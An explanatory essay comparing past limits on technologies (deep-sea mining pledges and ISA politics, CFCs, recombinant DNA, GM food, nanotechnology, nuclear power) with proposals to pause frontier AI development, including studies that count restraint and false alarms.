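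The pledge has not yet required its supporters to give up anything they were using. Microsoft gave up more when it promised not to sell facial recognition to police, because it had a product to withhold. Carmakers also have a growing alternative in lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt and made up nearly half of the global electric-car battery market in 2024.

The pledge could become expensive. Suppose a company makes 400,000 electric cars a year, each with 40 kilograms of nickel at $15 a kilogram. If seabed nickel were 10 percent cheaper, keeping the pledge would cost $24 million a year.

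The carmakers also have less power over miners than supermarkets had over food manufacturers. Steelmakers and arms manufacturers use the same metals, and refined nickel from the seabed looks like any other nickel. In 2025 the refiner Korea Zinc invested about $85 million in The Metals Company, the Canadian firm closest to mining the seabed. If carmakers boycotted that firm, it would lose some customers but could still sell to others.

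### Forty-six governments and an unfinished code

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, regulates mining on the seabed beyond national waters. It has had rules for exploring for nodules since 2000 but has never finished the rules for extracting them. In June 2021 the island state of Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of The Metals Company, used a treaty clause that gave the ISA two years to finish. The deadline passed in 2023 without an agreement.

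The number of states supporting a pause rose from 32 in August 2024 (Inter Press Service's *Pivotal Shift at Seabed Authority*, 2024) to 46 by the end of July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). Most of the ISA's 172 member states have not joined them, and the ISA has not adopted a moratorium. At the July 2026 meetings, its council extended an exploration contract for a subsidiary of The Metals Company (Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries*, 2026).

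The lack of mining rules has slowed the industry anyway. Many contractors told the ISA that this was why they had spent much less on exploration than planned. A government that wants a delay can therefore get one by disagreeing about the code, without voting for a moratorium. But this works only on companies that accept the ISA's authority.

### The American route around the ISA

The United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 US law lets the government license American companies to mine in international waters. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply under that law. The ISA's secretary-general replied that unilateral mining would violate international law. In April President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up such applications, and in January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for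 both exploration and mining in a single application.

By early December 2026 the administration had moved forward on three fronts, but it had not yet allowed anyone to mine.

| Proposal | Where | Stage reached | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Metals Company's combined application | International waters, about 65,000 square kilometres | NOAA expects to decide on certification by mid-December | An environmental review, then a decision on the permit |
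| The same company's second exploration licence | International waters, about 122,000 square kilometres | NOAA certified the application in May; conservation groups sued in September | An environmental review, then a decision on the licence |
| Leases near American Samoa | American waters, 31.5 million acres | One bidder won both leases in November | Exploration; mining would need further approval |

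The December decision would only start the environmental review and would not give permission to mine (PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). The company has said it expects the whole process to end by March 2027 (Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*).

The American Samoa sale suggests that few companies are in a hurry to invest. The only bidder paid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Three days before the sale, a Trump-appointed federal judge ruled that officials had broken the Endangered Species Act by reviewing only the leases, not the mining that might follow (Common Dreams, *Defying Judge and Risking 'Irreversible' Biodiversity Loss*).

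A Hawaii court has since made a similar ruling about 69 million acres near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. The lease sale there is still scheduled for 16 December because the ruling did not automatically cancel it, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Court rules against deep-sea mining lease near Mariana Islands* (2026). For now, American courts applying a 1973 wildlife law are a more direct obstacle to these leases than the carmakers' pledge or the 46 governments.

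## What the past cases share, and how far they apply to AI

Limits on technology have come about in very different ways, including court rulings on seabed leases, a letter from eleven biologists and a series of supermarket announcements. The table compares eleven of these limits with the position of frontier AI in late 2026. A question mark means the entry is a rough judgement.

| Case | Visible harm before action | Who had to comply | Substitute or other gain for industry | Rivals bound too? | Form | How long it lasted |
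|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners, US | Only loud test booms | One American manufacturer | Boeing kept selling slower jets | Only over American land | End of funding, then a speed limit | More than 50 years |
| Biological weapons | Little (?) | Every government | US had nuclear weapons instead | On paper; the Soviet Union cheated | Treaty without inspections | Since 1972 |
| Recombinant DNA | No | A few laboratories | Other experiments continued | Yes, voluntarily | Pause, then graded rules | 7 months; rules eased from 1978 |
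| Risky virus research, US | Laboratory accidents | 21 projects | None | Only with federal money | Funding halt | 3 years |
| Heritable genome editing | No | Many clinics and laboratories | Protects other gene therapies from scandal | In some countries | Voluntary moratorium, national bans | Broken by 2018; bans remain |
| New medicines, US | More than 100 deaths | Every drug maker | Customers' trust; old drugs stayed on sale | Yes, in the US | Review before sale | Since 1938 |
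| Nuclear reactors, US | No | Every reactor owner | Capped liability | Yes, in the US | Licence | Since 1954 |
| CFCs | Ozone hole, cause unproven | A few large producers (?) | Dearer substitutes to sell | Yes | Treaty cut, then phase-out | Permanent |
| GM food, Europe | No | Seed companies and importers | Shops could buy non-GM soya | Yes, in the EU | Halt in approvals; shops' own bans | Over 5 years; shops' bans longer |
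| Facial recognition for US police | High error rates in tests | Every seller; three took part | Police sales were small | No | Voluntary suspension | Since 2020, in part |
| Deep-sea mining | No | A few mining companies (?) | Carmakers can use other batteries | No; the US has its own route | Unfinished rules, buyers' pledges | No commercial mining yet |
| **Frontier AI, late 2026** | Limited, in the Hugging Face breach | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese (?) | Leaders might keep their lead (?) | No | Disclosure laws, voluntary promises | Too early to tell |

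Of these cases, only the American drug law clearly followed deaths from the product it restricted, so people can limit a technology before it causes a catastrophe. In almost every case, industry also had something to gain or little to lose. This pattern is not very informative, because anyone who looks hard enough can find a company that benefits from almost any rule.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

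CFCs had a few large producers, substitutes and a treaty that bound rivals. The table is not enough to tell which of these features mattered most, because no other case differs from CFCs in only one of them. Even if every answer were yes or no, the five columns between the case and its duration would allow 32 combinations, and with only eleven cases, most of them never occur.

The Montreal Protocol and Asilomar are also famous because they worked. Suppose campaigners called for restraint 100 times, industry had a substitute in 80 of those cases, and the success rate was 10% both with and without a substitute. A historian who studied only the ten successes would find a substitute in eight and might conclude that substitutes help, although in this example they made no difference.

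Several causes usually act at once. Counting nuclear power as a victory for precaution overstates precaution's role, because American utilities were giving up on reactors, largely for economic reasons, well before the Three Mile Island accident. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that utilities had deferred 122 of 191 projects and cancelled nine by late 1975.

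### The nanotechnology moratorium that never came

A fair comparison also needs calls for precaution that failed. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group, published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The group asked governments for an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. It also wanted work on molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical way of building products atom by atom, to stop "even in the laboratory" until society had understood and assessed it, as quoted in Reason's *The Smaller the Better*.

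Nanotechnology officials and observers thought ETC's report raised important questions but called its recommendations misguided, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group that itself worried about molecular manufacturing, rejected a halt to all nanotechnology research in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003). ETC had asked for somewhat less than that, but its proposal was easy to misread because it combined a limit on existing materials with a ban on machines that did not yet exist. Reason's writer objected that ETC's leader wanted to delay the technology despite believing it might end hunger and disease.

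ETC Group got some of the precautions it wanted, but governments did not adopt the moratorium. Its *Size Matters!*, published in April 2003, focused on synthetic nanoparticles and criticised the lack of rules in Europe and North America to protect workers who handled them. That December, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering rejected a moratorium in 2004, but recommended that laboratories and factories treat nanoparticles as hazardous until scientists knew more. The EU later required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in their ingredient lists.

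Semiconductor Digest credited the same group with helping to keep GM products out of Europe and Africa, so the failure probably wasn't due to a lack of campaigning skill. Nanomaterials had many uses in unrelated industries, and no small group of buyers could shut them out as the supermarkets had shut out GM soya. Europeans had just lived through mad cow disease when they turned against GM food, whereas nanotechnology's best-known danger, self-copying machines that turn everything into "grey goo", came from speculation and a novel.

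### Attempts to count restraint

Nobody has yet built the molecular factories that ETC feared. The research group AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a plausible case of resistance to a technology, even though the best-known demand to resist it failed. But technical difficulty and a lack of funding could explain the absence of these factories just as well as resistance could, and every study of restraint has to deal with such alternative explanations.

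The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas has collected the most candidate cases, in a list of about 160 technologies that were delayed, held back or abandoned, though many still need proper analysis. Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember weapons that armies used and forget the ones nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

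That is a real bias, but a long list of abandoned technologies can be biased in the opposite direction. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. The electric cars also had poor batteries, which is a simpler explanation and has nothing to do with restraint.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, counting a case only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would mainly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one to investigate. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the three studies Jeffrey Heninger has completed.

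| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements after accidents |
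| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for Covid-19 | Ethics boards get more blame for harming volunteers than for delaying vaccines |

The estimates come from AI Impacts, and each spans a factor of ten. If they are even roughly right, people have turned down very large sums. But the researchers chose cases in which they already suspected restraint, so the three studies can help explain how restraint happens but can't show how often it does.

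Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, relies on judgement more openly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists technologies that she would "guess" have substantial economic value and that safety or ethical concerns have greatly slowed. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. She concedes that some entries, such as chemical weapons, may not be useful.

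A better method would start from a list that someone compiled for another purpose. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* does this for a related question, whether technologies catch up quickly after a pause, by searching several hundred graphs of technological progress. A researcher could likewise take every technology that experts once predicted and check which ones companies deliberately held back.

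Newer studies have not solved the selection problem. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, examined fifty older ways of controlling people and organisations, including football referees and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. If that held for AI, Anthropic would have less reason to wait for its rivals. But people are more likely to remember a lone rule that spread than one that its inventor dropped. The first step they ask of AI companies, publishing who has the power to stop a project, is also a much smaller burden than a 90-day wait.

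*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. It cites an earlier study of 40 public cases, which described the stages of a campaign against an algorithm, but criticises that study for treating abandonment mainly as a reaction to possible harm. This approach leaves out projects that organisations cancel before anyone outside hears of them.

### Four false alarms out of 88

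A legislator may worry more about restricting something harmless than about whether restraint is possible. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner studied how often harmless things have been restricted. Most of the report covers the opposite mistake, in which companies and governments ignored warnings, as they did with leaded petrol.

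*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) was the first to examine a set of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. Hansen and colleagues found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and by interviewing experts. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the activity did not pose that risk.

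| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

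The other three false alarms were swine flu, a maize disease and food irradiation. In two of the four cases, officials did too much rather than holding something back. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disease. In 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize to make up for a crop disease that proved much milder than feared. Saccharin only had to carry a warning label. Irradiation, which kills bacteria in food, was the only one of the four cases in which regulators held up a harmless technology for years.

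The agency concluded in its publicity that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", as PreventionWeb reported, but the study can't show that. Its 88 cases are false alarms that critics alleged, many of them in a few books, rather than a sample of precautionary rules. Each weak allegation on the list lowers the share of confirmed false alarms, even though regulators were no more accurate. The list also misses useful products that a rule discouraged so early that nobody wrote about them. Even if a risk is real, the rule against it may have cost too much.

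The share of false alarms depends mostly on the unsettled cases. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is less than 5 percent. But if regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and every one turned out to be harmless, the share would be 41 percent. One of the 32 is GM food, which is harder to call unsettled after the 2016 National Academies review of its safety.

In a critique carried by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objects that Hansen and Tickner cannot count an alarm as false unless it led to regulation, however much harm it did. The Alliance is wrong that Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence on MMR unsettled, but its objection is sound, because many parents refused the vaccine although no regulator told them to. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published their full list so that it could be checked.

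A false alarm about AI might be even harder to recognise. If governments slowed development and no catastrophe followed, supporters could say the delay had prevented one, and opponents could say the danger had never existed. Researchers would have to treat the case as unsettled unless later work showed that the models had been safe all along.

### Where AI resembles the past cases

A rule on frontier AI would have to bind only a few companies, as the CFC treaty did at first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that most frontier development takes place in the United States, so a short domestic pause could stop much of it. However, the number of companies the rule must cover will grow, because those a few months behind will soon reach the level of capability that first worried legislators.

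Frontier developers also depend on a few suppliers for specialised chips, which governments can track. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but the concentration is real regardless of that aim. Gene editing had no comparable bottleneck, since many clinics had the equipment for it by 2018.

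This bottleneck becomes less useful as training gets more efficient. The estimates Barnett cites suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 25,000 chips today would need about 2,800 in two years at the slower rate, and only about seven at the faster one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore restrict not only training but also some research, including work on more efficient chips. This limit would be much broader than the one biologists accepted in 1974.

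An AI pause could also become harder to keep over time as computing power grows, whereas the limit on CFCs became easier to tighten. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a plan in which the United States and China would halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while continuing to add computing power. Suppose a country would need eight months of secret work at the start of the halt to build a model beyond the agreed limit. If its computing power quadrupled during the halt, it might need only two months, and its rival would have less time to notice and respond.

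Public opinion on AI has become more like public opinion in the past cases. In 2022 Maas listed public aversion among the features that had helped earlier restraint but were weak or absent for AI. Since then, polls have found large majorities for safety rules even if they slow development, and voters have rejected dozens of data centres. The other features Maas listed are still weak or absent for AI. Restraint was easier when one institution controlled a technology and when years of work on it brought no profit along the way. With AI, several competing companies sell each new generation of models.

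### Where AI differs

CFCs had a limited number of uses, and engineers could find substitutes for one use at a time. Frontier models are useful in almost every office job, so a limit would affect far more customers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued that general-purpose technologies always spread eventually, but this can take centuries. Muslim printers in the Ottoman Empire opened their first press in the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Amodei is asking for a delay of only a year or two. Customers can keep using their current model during a delay, but developers who have paid for new data centres have no equally good way to replace the lost sales.

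A finished model is much harder to recall than the poisonous elixir of 1937, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can fit on a portable drive. Barnett adds that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and that a country could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Limits on training and release therefore have to come before the danger is certain, which makes false alarms more likely.

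AI also changes faster than legislators usually work. Congress took five years to pass the drug law of 1938, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. AI companies release more powerful systems every few months, which CFC producers did not do. AI earns money sooner, too. In a reply to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one reader argues that policymakers will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power, because a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later.

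AI's military value is the largest difference between it and most of the cases in the table. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by Maas's count, and abandoned most of them. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading rivals, kept theirs.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control but let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies that compare AI with nuclear technology, cites the warning that a plan which locks in one country's advantage will look unfair to its rivals. Amodei's proposal, which would keep the United States ahead of China, has the same weakness.
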